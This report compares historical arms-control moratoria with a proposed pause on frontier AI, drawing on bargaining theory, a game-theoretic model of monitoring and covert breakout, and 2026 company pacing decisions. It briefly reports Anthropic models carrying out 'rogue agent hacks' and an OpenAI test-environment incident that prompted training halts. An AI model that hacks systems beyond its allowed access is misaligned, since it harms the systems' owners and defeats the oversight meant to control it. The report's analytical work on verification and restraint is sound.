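At the end of 2002, the freeze was still holding back much more material than the secret centrifuge programme could supply. The suspension of oil deliveries was a punishment for that programme. Its supporters argued that the United States could not go on paying a government that was deceiving it, and Congress might have stopped the money anyway. But the suspension did not stop the centrifuge programme, and North Korea responded by restarting plutonium production, which inspectors had under control. Its first bomb test, less than four years later, used plutonium. North Korea never finished the two large reactors, which had decayed too badly while work on them was banned.

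## Why a party advances while talks go on, and when it does not

The Soviet Union, Iran and North Korea each built up a capability while their diplomats were discussing limits on it. They did not need to be unusually dishonest to do so. Their incentive amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. The talks last longer than a useful advance takes.
2. The rules permit the advance, or the other parties can't easily see it.
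3. The advance pays whether the talks succeed or fail. If they succeed, the party has more to trade away (leverage). If they fail, it already has the capability (insurance).
4. The other parties will probably respond slowly or weakly.

If all four conditions hold, a party does better by advancing than by waiting, even if it sincerely wants an agreement. Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, including gaining an advantage over the rival, though commentators often take negotiations as a sign that states have become more cooperative.

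### Testing the premises

Talks have usually lasted long enough for a party to complete an advance. The Geneva talks had gone on for nearly three years when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and its series of tests took 65 days. Iran got the Isfahan plant ready to make uranium gas within about a year of promising to suspend enrichment. North Korea's centrifuges are the exception. The CIA dated the start of that effort to about 2000, and outsiders first saw a plant in 2010, so North Korea can't have counted on any one round of talks to last that long.

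Most of the slow work was either permitted or secret, including test preparations on both sides before 1961, construction at Isfahan and North Korea's purchases abroad. But the two boldest steps were neither permitted nor secret. The Soviet Union broke a public pledge when it resumed testing in September 1961, and North Korea told the IAEA in December 2002 that it was ending the freeze. Both governments had already done the slow work, and neither seems to have feared the response enough to hold back.

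An advance can serve as leverage only if others know about it, but as insurance it is safest kept secret from rivals. Iran openly enriched uranium to nearly 20 per cent and exchanged it for sanctions relief in 2014. North Korea gained no leverage from its centrifuges while they were secret, and when the United States found out, it stopped the fuel oil shipments and refused to bargain. Leverage can also run out, as Iran's has begun to do since inspectors lost track of its uranium.

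States that expected a weak response were mostly right. The United States took more than half a year to resume atmospheric tests, and governments let about six months pass while North Korea could extract its plutonium. Iran was right for four years, during which censures, sanctions and sabotage did not stop it from enriching uranium to 60 per cent. It was proved wrong in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed its enrichment plants.

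Trouble in the talks may also lead a party to advance, whereas the argument assumes that the advance causes the trouble. In March 1961, four months before Khrushchev announced his decision to test, the Soviet delegation withdrew its consent to a single administrator for the control system. Either the stalled talks gave him a reason to test, or he was already losing interest in a ban and let the talks stall. A delegation's conduct in negotiations rarely shows which explanation is right. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history of the later test-ban talks from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a delaying tactic called "quicksand", in which a delegation responds to a proposal with a mass of questions and demands for definitions. It adds that a call for an inquiry may be a way to delay or an honest attempt to solve a hard problem.

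The pace of the advance is better evidence. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent grew faster after the Vienna talks failed, which suggests that the failure caused at least part of the growth. Iran had also largely stopped advancing under the interim freeze of 2013.

### Why rivals cannot promise restraint

Promises of restraint can fail even when both rivals would be better off with restraint. Political scientists have explained why in their work on a related question, why states fight wars. War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there should always be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments fail to reach one. They may conceal or exaggerate their strength to get better terms, or they may be unable to commit to a settlement because no higher authority enforces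 it and one of them will later have a reason to break it.

This commitment problem is worst when power is shifting. Suppose that state A would win a war today with probability p₁, and from the next period onwards with a higher probability p₂. State B knows that A will demand more once it is stronger. Fearon shows that B does better to attack now if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here c is B's cost of fighting, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much B values the next period compared with the present one. For a patient state, δ is close to 1 and the right-hand side is close to zero, so almost any lasting loss of power outweighs a one-off cost of war. In this model B understands A's motives perfectly and may fight even if it expects no attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

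Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism in surprise attacks, civil wars and coups. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting.

In an example with invented numbers, two states, A and B, share an income of 100 a year. A war would permanently destroy a tenth of that income and give the remaining 90 a year to the winner. A has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 70 per cent chance from next year on.

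- If B fights now, it can expect 60 per cent of 90, or 54 a year.
- A can expect 36 a year from fighting now, so a permanent split of 55 for B and 45 for A would suit both.
- From next year A can expect 63 a year from fighting, so it will no longer accept 45. B will get 37 at most.
- Even if A gives B the whole 100 this year, by the fourth year B will have received less in total than it could expect from fighting.

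A would gladly promise to be content with 45 for ever, but B has no reason to believe it.

Fearon and Powell write about war, not moratoria, but their reasoning also applies to other damaging steps a state might take when it fears falling behind, such as leaving an agreement, imposing sanctions or building up its own arms. If a party to a halt expects its rival to come out of the talks stronger, it has a reason to act before that happens, even if the rival offers assurances. The timing of Israel's attack in 2025 fits this pattern, since Iran's stock was growing faster than ever.

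The problem is harder when the thing under negotiation is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, and Fearon suggests a main reason was that it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Iran and North Korea have a similar reason to keep their nuclear material. Once they give it up, they have less leverage to hold the other side to its promises, and the American withdrawal in 2018 from the nuclear deal with Iran made that worry more reasonable.

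Fearon and Powell also suggest how war can be avoided. A rising state can gain by limiting its own new strength, because it may then avoid being attacked. Iran did something like this in 2014 when it diluted or converted its most dangerous uranium, which was more convincing than a promise not to use it. Powell adds, drawing on another of Fearon's models, that a series of concessions need not lead to war if each one changes the balance of power only slightly. The danger comes from a single step that changes it abruptly. This favours agreements in which the sides exchange concessions in small instalments.

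*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI and claims that the commitment problem creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence. By Powell's reasoning, the risk depends on how abruptly a lead in AI turns into power. Rivals can keep adjusting the terms between them if armies and economies take years to absorb each new model, but a promise of restraint is worth very little if a lead of a few months is enough to dominate everyone else. Disagreement about a pause often starts with disagreement about how abrupt this shift would be.

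### Inspection that reveals too much

If a halt stops both sides, power doesn't shift, so the commitment problem doesn't arise. Each side then needs only to be sure that the other has stopped, which inspectors could confirm. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so seldom agree to such an arrangement.

In the model, one state could arm in secret while another watches it. For an agreement to work, inspections must give the watcher a good enough chance of detecting a violation that cheating isn't worthwhile, without revealing so much that the watcher would rather attack, or outbuild the other side, than keep the agreement. An agreement needs more inspection when a state could cheat faster or gain more by cheating, but it can allow less when more military secrets lie close to the limited activity.

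Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state makes forbidden missiles in a factory that also makes permitted ones. Its rival needs a 60 per cent chance of catching a violation. Inspectors who could go anywhere in the factory would provide that, but they would also learn how to defeat the permitted missiles. Once inspection is thorough enough to give a 50 per cent chance of detection, the rival has learned so much that it would do better to break the agreement, so no level of inspection satisfies both sides. If the inspectors instead stay outside and use a sensor at the gate that registers only whether a departing missile is of the forbidden type, they learn less about everything else. The state can then safely accept inspection that gives up to, say, a 70 per cent chance of detection, and any level between 60 and 70 per cent satisfies both sides.

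American negotiators found a solution of this kind for the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range nuclear missiles. In the first round of talks they demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. In the second round they proposed access to a single production site and a sensor there, and both governments came to see the risk as mild.

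Iraq is the paper's most troubling case. It had stopped its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. It planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. The office that had hidden them also guarded Saddam Hussein, the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings of his meetings show officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003. There is strong evidence that Iraq obstructed the inspectors to protect the regime. The paper's further claim, that there would have been no war if Iraq could have proved it had disarmed without endangering the regime, is much harder to establish, because the American government also wanted Saddam gone.

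A refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of cheating, because states can have other reasons to refuse. Khrushchev feared that inspectors would discover how weak the Soviet Union was. British leaders opposed inspection in the early 1930s partly because it would expose how few war supplies they had. Iran worries that inspection reports could help an attacker find its uranium. North Korea refused visits to undeclared sites in 2008 and turned out to be hiding centrifuges, but from the outside its refusal looked much like Iraq's.

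Coe and Vaynman also conclude that if inspection revealed nothing of military value, rivals could always agree, however fast one of them could cheat and however slowly the other would respond. They reason that with good enough inspection, a party whose rival cheats is no worse off than if there had been no agreement. The test halt of 1958 is evidence against this claim. The American test organisation shrank during the halt, so when the Soviet Union resumed testing, the United States was slower to respond than it would have been without the halt.

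AI developers would face a severe form of the trade-off. An inspector able to confirm what a data centre is training might also learn how the developer does it, or copy the finished model. The same chips serve ordinary customers. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes the dilemma states face over any technology with both civilian and military applications, since they want to restrain military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral monitor that reports only whether a party is complying, though they note that both sides would have to trust it to be impartial and to keep spies out.

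### The tests that did not wreck a treaty

The three cases in this report are famous because something went wrong, so they can't show how often halts fail. Some arguments about AI have the same weakness. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, advises Washington to talk to Beijing but sign nothing, citing two treaties. Japan abandoned the naval limits of 1922 in the mid-1930s, and the Soviet Union secretly built biological weapons after agreeing to ban them. The Soviet case is a fair warning for AI, where violations might also be hard to see. The naval case is less clear. Coe and Vaynman count the limits as a partial success because they restrained the building of large warships for over a decade and each power could see what the others were building without inspections.

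In the early 1990s, by contrast, three nuclear powers stopped testing before anyone had agreed to negotiate a ban: the Soviet Union in October 1991, France in April 1992 and the United States that autumn. Opposition at home had made testing politically difficult, a factor the four premises leave out. In Kazakhstan, a mass movement formed after tests leaked radioactivity in February 1989. According to UNIDIR's history, it is widely credited with forcing Moscow to cancel 11 of the 18 tests planned for that year. The French Greens won almost 15 per cent in regional elections shortly before President Mitterrand announced his halt. The US Congress attached a nine-month halt to a spending bill that President George H. W. Bush was unwilling to veto before an election.

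Few people expected these halts to last. Days after announcing France's halt, Mitterrand said that the country would have to continue assuring its defence if the other powers were stubborn. According to a leaked memo, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, was willing to resume testing early in 1992. The halts seem to have lasted because other powers reciprocated. *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel, 2019) recounts that the United States did not respond to an earlier Soviet halt, which began in August 1985, and that the Soviet military eventually forced Mikhail Gorbachev to allow tests again.

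Von Hippel, a physicist, took part in the American review of 1993. The weapons laboratories wanted 15 more tests, the most the law allowed, but the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, wasn't convinced that they needed any. As he remembers it, one laboratory director then told her that they could agree with her if they got as much funding for not testing as for testing. The White House then protected a budget of at least $3.6 billion a year for the weapons programme, and the laboratories invested in giant lasers and in computers that simulate explosions. In effect, the United States paid for insurance that didn't require testing. It also hedged openly. *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards*, an official fact sheet, makes keeping the basic capability to resume tests a condition of joining a treaty.

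In July 1993 President Clinton extended the American testing halt until at least September 1994, "as long as no other nation tests". He said that if another country did test, he would order preparations for American tests and ask Congress to approve them (*The President's Radio Address*, Clinton, 1993). China tested on 5 October. The White House ordered the preparations that same day, but said the final decision would depend on factors including progress towards a treaty and the effect on the spread of nuclear weapons (*Statement by the Press Secretary on Nuclear Testing by China*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 1993). Von Hippel, by then working at the White House, had argued against carrying out the threat because Russia and Britain would test too. The United States extended its halt again in March 1994.

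Formal negotiations began in Geneva in January 1994. China kept testing throughout. Medalia (2006), in *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban*, counts seven Chinese tests between October 1993 and July 1996, while von Hippel counts eight. France had halted its testing but carried out six more tests between September 1995 and January 1996. Both countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on the day it opened for signature, 24 September 1996. Johnson (2013), in *Embedding the CTBT in norms, law and practice*, wrote that no country had tested after signing it.

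The tests did so little damage partly because both countries promised to stop after them. France announced its plan for eight tests three months before the first. In August 1995, still before the first test, it committed to a ban on tests of every size once the series was over. China announced in June 1996 that it would stop after one more test, and it did.

Outside scrutiny also helped. VERTIC, the London verification group, used public satellite images and earthquake data to publish details of China's 1993 test within hours. China first tried to pass the test off as an earthquake, but admitted to it the next day. It then publicly committed, for the first time, to a test ban by 1996.

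The size of the advance probably mattered more. France and China already had working arsenals, and a few more underground tests did not change what the United States or Russia could do to them. In Powell's terms, power shifted by less than the treaty was worth. The Americans could therefore respond weakly, and a strong response might have restarted testing everywhere. By contrast, North Korea's plutonium in 2003 turned a state with perhaps one or two bombs' worth of material into one with several.

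India, which had not tested during the talks, posed the most serious threat to the treaty. In August 1996 it blocked the text in Geneva after demanding that the nuclear powers first agree to a timetable for giving up their weapons, and supporters had to take the treaty to the UN General Assembly instead. India tested two years later, in 1998.

The 1990s were also a favourable time for a halt because the Cold War had just ended. If states mostly sign agreements they can safely monitor, as Coe and Vaynman argue, the agreements that survive will come largely from the easier cases, and a list of successes will be as unrepresentative as a list of failures. The test ban is also only a partial success. Simon Cleobury, in RSIS's *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?* (2024), points out that the test-ban treaty has never entered into force, that Russia has withdrawn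 its ratification, and that a state could secretly prepare to test during a moratorium. Medalia records that American experts still disagreed in 2001 about whether Russia had been testing in secret.

### What would have happened without the halt

Even a halt that ends in a breakout may reduce the total amount of dangerous activity. The freeze at Yongbyon is the clearest example, since it prevented much more plutonium production than North Korea's secret centrifuges could offset at the time.

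The case is weaker for the halt of 1958–61, which seems to have mostly postponed tests. The three powers carried out 231 atmospheric tests from 1953 to 1958, or about 38 a year. At that rate they would have held some 110 more during the 34 months of the halt. But the Soviet Union and the United States then tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, about 120 more than in two years at the old rate. The comparison is rough, because the later figure includes underground tests and leaves out Britain, and the Berlin crisis might have led to more testing anyway.

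When a reactor stops for a year, the programme loses that year's plutonium, because the reactor can't run above its capacity later to make it up. During the halt in nuclear testing, weapons designers could keep working and test their ideas afterwards. A pause on large AI training runs would be more like the test halt if research and data centre construction continued, because developers would resume with better methods and more chips.

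## How much warning an AI pause would give

The 2015 deal kept Iran at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb. A proposal that appeared online in September 2026, shortly before Trump and Xi met in Washington, would design an AI pause the same way. Negotiators would estimate how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the permitted models to dangerous ones, and set the limit so that this breakout time was at least two to three years.

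### A limit set by distance from danger

The proposal counts a model as dangerous if it could carry out recursive self-improvement without human help or would enable people to attack others with biological weapons. A simpler treaty would forbid such models and allow everything weaker. The author objects that AI speeds up AI research. A developer whose models are 80 per cent of the way to the danger point has better AI assistants than it had at 60 per cent, so it covers the last 20 per cent faster and may finish before anyone notices that it has started.

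The last stretch of uranium enrichment is also fast, since a country that has reached 60 per cent has done most of the work of reaching weapons grade. Physicists can calculate how fast that stretch is, but for AI the evidence is indirect. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it has become better at building the next generation of AI. This is fairly good evidence that AI is speeding up AI development, at least at one company, but it doesn't show how much stronger the effect would become near the danger point.

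Estimates of how much warning an AI pause would give rest only on assumptions. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models progress from the point when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that research with the same chips is ten times as fast at the end of this period as at the beginning. Under that assumption, a developer working at full speed needs about 15 months for the first half of the progress and about 3 for the second. Negotiators who set the limit at the halfway point and expected nine months of warning, half the total, would get about three.

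The September proposal uses two to three years to leave a margin for error. If an estimate of three years turned out to be two years too long, there would still be a year to act, but an estimate of one year might leave only four months.

Keeping this margin would mean setting the limit below models that already exist, because the author thinks that developers are only one to two years from full self-improvement at the current pace. The proposal suggests destroying the weights of the strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6. Even that might not be enough, because the best models that anyone can download are, by the author's estimate, six to eight months behind the frontier, and no government can recall them. On these figures, the downloadable models are very roughly one and a half to two and a half years from the danger point. Negotiators could therefore reach the two-year minimum only if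 the more optimistic estimates are right, or if they also restricted chips, which would slow down anyone who broke out.

The limit would also have to change if training methods improved. If someone leaked a method that was 20 per cent more efficient, the authority overseeing the pause might order the destruction of the strongest permitted model and go back a generation. Two governments that had struggled to agree on one limit would then have to accept a stricter one at short notice. The government that lost more would have a reason to dispute the estimated efficiency gain.

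There is no agreed way to measure the distance, either. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to pace AI, let alone to get every frontier developer to agree on how.

### Why the estimate would be worse than Iran's

American officials could estimate Iran's breakout time because inspectors had counted its centrifuges and weighed its uranium. Several features of AI would make such an estimate less reliable.

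Other governments can reasonably ask Iran to give up its 60 per cent uranium, but no government would ship AI chips abroad as a gesture of good faith, because companies use them to serve paying customers. Anyone estimating the warning time cautiously would therefore have to assume that a country could move a large part of its commercial chips to a forbidden training run.

Iran's breakout time changed when it installed centrifuges or accumulated enriched uranium, and inspectors with access could see both. AI software can improve without new hardware, so a country's breakout time in AI could fall because of an idea tested in a small experiment. Other countries might keep using the old estimate for months.

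When Iran diluted its most highly enriched uranium gas in 2014, inspectors could confirm that the gas was gone. Model files can be copied, so a developer that deletes a model cannot easily prove that no copy survives. Anyone who stole the file would also reach the owner's level at once, however long that had been estimated to take.

Finally, several companies are at or near the frontier, while the Iran deal covered one programme under one government. Each company has its own methods and chips. The amount of warning depends on the shortest breakout time among them, and a government might not know which company has it.

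The nuclear comparison is still useful. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* recommends arms control as a model for declared thresholds, verification and crisis channels, but expresses doubt that it can be one for enforcement. The article also raises the questions of whether Beijing would pause while American companies held a lead, and whether Washington would accept a freeze it could not confirm. Gan's paper models both questions.

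### Four outcomes

In Gan's main example, a leading country and a follower agree to stop capability research for 36 months but continue safety research. The follower is six months behind. If it secretly resumed capability research on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped.

The follower needs 12 months to close a six-month lag because its progress slows as it catches up. At first, about 81 per cent of that progress comes from adopting methods the leader has already developed. As the gap closes, fewer of these methods remain, and the follower has to rely on its own, much slower research. Gan calls the 12 months the catch-up time. It is a breakout time measured to the leader's level, whereas the September proposal measures to the danger point.

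Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for controlling the technology. The countries share control equally unless one of them breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI costs a country 0.8 and pausing costs it 0.2. This produces four possible payoffs:

- If both pause, each gets 2.5. It has a 90 per cent chance of keeping 3 (1 for survival and half of the 4 for control), which is worth 2.7, and it pays 0.2.
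- If one advances and the other does not respond in time, the one that advanced gets 3.2.
- The country that was still waiting gets 0.6.
- If both race, each gets 1.0.

Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race. But without monitoring, each does better by advancing: it gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other advances. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios used in July for the AI companies' position.

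### Monitoring that deters and that both sides will pay for

Inspectors can change this calculation if they might discover the advance early enough. If they do, the other country restarts its own programme, and the two end up in a race. The threat to restart is believable because the other country gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting.

A country considering breaking out therefore compares a sure 2.5 with a gamble that yields 1.0 if inspectors catch it in time and 3.2 if they don't. If the chance of being caught in time is 32 per cent, the gamble is also worth 2.5 on average, so any higher chance deters the country. Inspectors have to detect the breakout within the response window, which in the main example is as long as the catch-up time because Gan assumes that the other country can restart immediately.

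Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make while an advance was under way. The chance that they find nothing during a window of w months is e^(−mw). To deter a breakout, m must satisfy

m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383 / w

A shorter window therefore requires more intensive monitoring. Gan sets the cost of monitoring to each country at 27 times m, the number of findings a month. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.0556, findings a month.

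Monitoring has to be intensive enough to deter a breakout and light enough for both countries to accept. The minimum intensity that deters equals the maximum both would accept when the window is 6.89 months (0.383/0.0556), which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, the burden of the monitoring needed to deter a breakout outweighs the benefit of the agreement.

### Why the window shrinks

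In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months with or without a pause. Because twice as many chips do not make research twice as fast, research capacity doubles only once a year. During the pause neither country's models improve, so the visible gap stays the same. But a follower that breaks out later starts from the same models with more chips. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two.

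At month 12, the window is 8.61 months, so deterrence requires 0.383/8.61, or 0.0445, findings a month. Monitoring at that rate reduces the agreement's value to each country by 27 × 0.0445, or about 1.20, from 2.5 to 1.30. That is still better than the 1.0 each would get from a race. By month 24, the reduction is 1.80, which leaves only 0.70, so both countries would rather race.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Cost of monitoring | What the pause is then worth | Better than racing (1.0)? |
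|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

Even if nobody cheats, the window reaches the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the agreement is no longer worthwhile.

Gan's result suggests that a halt binding both sides may not fully avoid the commitment problem. The countries' visible positions stay the same, but each country's ability to break out grows with every data centre it builds. This construction would have the same effect as the construction at Isfahan.

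The time needed to reach dangerous AI would also shrink during a pause. In Gan's scenario, a country with the leader's compute needs 18 months at full speed to get from the frozen level to AI that surpasses all human scientists. It needs 11.2 months if it starts after a year of waiting, and 6.5 months after two years. The two-to-three-year margin in the September proposal would shrink in the same way unless the treaty also limited chips. Gan assumes that compute keeps growing, but in the model, an agreement that stopped this growth would also stop the window from shrinking.

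### What moves the date

Gan recalculates the date under other assumptions.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement pays |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never pays |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never pays |
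| The rivals are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never pays |
| The rivals are equal, and only a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would remain worthwhile until month 31.8, when too little time would be left for a breakout to succeed before the scheduled restart. If it cost twice as much, the countries would not enter the agreement at all.

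Agreements between close rivals are harder. A follower with as much compute as the leader depends less on borrowed methods, so it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the countries would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be only 3.45 months and an agreement could begin. If the two are equally capable, a secret advance immediately puts one ahead, so an agreement can work only if a small lead is not decisive. Gan writes about countries, but Anthropic and OpenAI are probably more like close rivals than like the clear leader and follower in the main example, so a pause between companies would need better monitoring.

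Shared safety research makes the pause more valuable. In the simulation, it reduces the chance of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 per cent risk in the payoffs. The payoff from a joint pause is then 2.6, the critical window falls to 5.44 months, and the agreement remains worthwhile until month 25.5. The safety programme also makes breaking out less tempting, because it is open to inspection and ends if either country breaks out.

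The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that the United States and China pause AI development from 2035 to 2040. Gan treats this plan as a test case and concludes that its terms on monitoring, response and safety research would decide whether the pause could last. In this model, even the more favourable dates in the table fall within the first three of those five years.

### How far to trust the dates

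Month 18.9 is not a forecast, because it depends on values of survival and control that Gan has no evidence for and did not try to estimate. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgement.

The date depends heavily on the risks. In the full simulation, which is more pessimistic than the payoffs in the main example, a race from the start of the pause leads to catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. A race that dangerous is worse for the leader than letting the follower overtake it, so nobody would believe the leader's threat to restart. The threat becomes believable after about six months of safety research, and the agreement is then worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race ends in catastrophe 28 per cent of the time, the countries gain so little from a pause that the agreement stops being worthwhile almost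 at once. In every variant where the countries have any time to respond, the window shrinks as compute grows.

Deterrence in this model is also fairly weak. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that tried to break out would succeed 68 per cent of the time. It holds back only because on average it would lose more than it gained by trying, which assumes that its government weighs the risks as Gan does. Even the most monitoring the countries would pay for at the start of the pause has about a 49 per cent chance of catching an advance in time, so a government could not be fairly sure of catching its rival under this agreement.

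The model also assumes that overtaking the frozen leader is decisive, which may be wrong. Suppose the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader, but then has nobody ahead to learn from, and its own research is only about 13 per cent as fast as the leader's would be. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, in month 39.6. The follower's breakout matters if it can use its temporary lead, for instance to attack or to extract concessions, but it isn't decisive if only finishing first counts. In that case, a secret advance by the leader is more worrying, because the leader is already closer to the finish. Gan simply assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond to such an advance.

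The inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm, and both governments believe every finding. The cost of monitoring includes only resources, not the secrets inspectors might learn about a rival, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. False alarms, doubts about findings or exposed secrets would probably make an agreement harder to reach. Even without these problems, two countries that could both gain from a pause may race, because each does best by racing if it expects the other to race.

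### What the companies did in 2026

Months before there was any pause to break, Anthropic and OpenAI had taken positions that made a company's restraint depend on what others did first. In June, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It expected to slow down or pause itself if other developers verifiably did the same. It wrote that the systems for verifying this would have to prevent a bad actor from using a slowdown to "jump ahead in secret" (quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation). A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments had to set the rules, not companies acting alone.

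After the Hugging Face break-in in July, both companies nevertheless stopped some training on their own. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported on 7 August that OpenAI was slowing work on its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the break-in and Astra had prompted its new safeguards.

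OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a program rewards the model for completing tasks. According to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news service Yicai, some of the paused training had already resumed by the time of the announcement. The largest planned run was still on hold, and OpenAI was using smaller runs to study how its models behaved. Altman said he still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones.

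Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents involving its own models. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who called such pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further than his company's announcement in a statement quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026). He said that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

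On 25 September OpenAI announced another halt after a further incident in a test environment. The company stopped training and evaluating its latest models and stopped using them internally with tools, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Public products were unaffected, and the company said it might pause again. By 23 October, when it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI was resuming frontier training with stronger safeguards.

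The companies also released stronger models that autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and by mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model it had slowed in August.

On 30 November Amodei announced further restraint. Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, The Straits Times reported. After training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving future ones. Amodei had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement takes off, in which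 case the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

### Pacing, hedging or breakout?

The releases were an open advance where no limit applied. The companies announced them, and no agreement or settled expectation forbade them. Altman had said that new models were coming, and Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training". This puts the releases in the same category as Iran's enrichment during the Vienna talks, rather than with breakouts or covert advances. The comparison makes Iran look better than it should, because Iran was exceeding limits that the European governments considered still in force. The AI companies also had no formal talks on a pause to take advantage of.

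The interruptions in training were closer to a moratorium. They were declared, voluntary and uninspected, but each company decided alone when its halt began and ended, and neither tied it to negotiations. OpenAI said its smaller runs in August tested safeguards. They would also count as hedging if they had prepared the company to resume quickly, and the experiments at Los Alamos showed that the same run could do both. Some commenters quoted by 刘 wondered whether companies would start to use safety as an excuse for runs that had gone badly. They offered no evidence that OpenAI had done so, but nobody outside the company could have told whether it had.

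Anthropic's 14-day wait is a mild form of pacing. It delays the feedback from each new model into the next, and that feedback makes the last stretch fast. Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait.

Critics doubt that a company can lead the AI race and also slow it down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei called for restraint. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company has more influence on other companies' safety practices, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. He calls a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's strategy pushes other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as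 towards better safety, and that even the best current safety practices are far from adequate.

AI companies have the same incentive that the nuclear powers had. A company in the lead has more influence over any rules that governments adopt, and it keeps its lead if they adopt none. The calls for pacing may still be sincere. Delaying a major model by six weeks is costly for a company that has just sold shares to the public, and it is better evidence of intent than an essay. But Anthropic chose the delay itself and could end it in January without breaking a promise to anyone.

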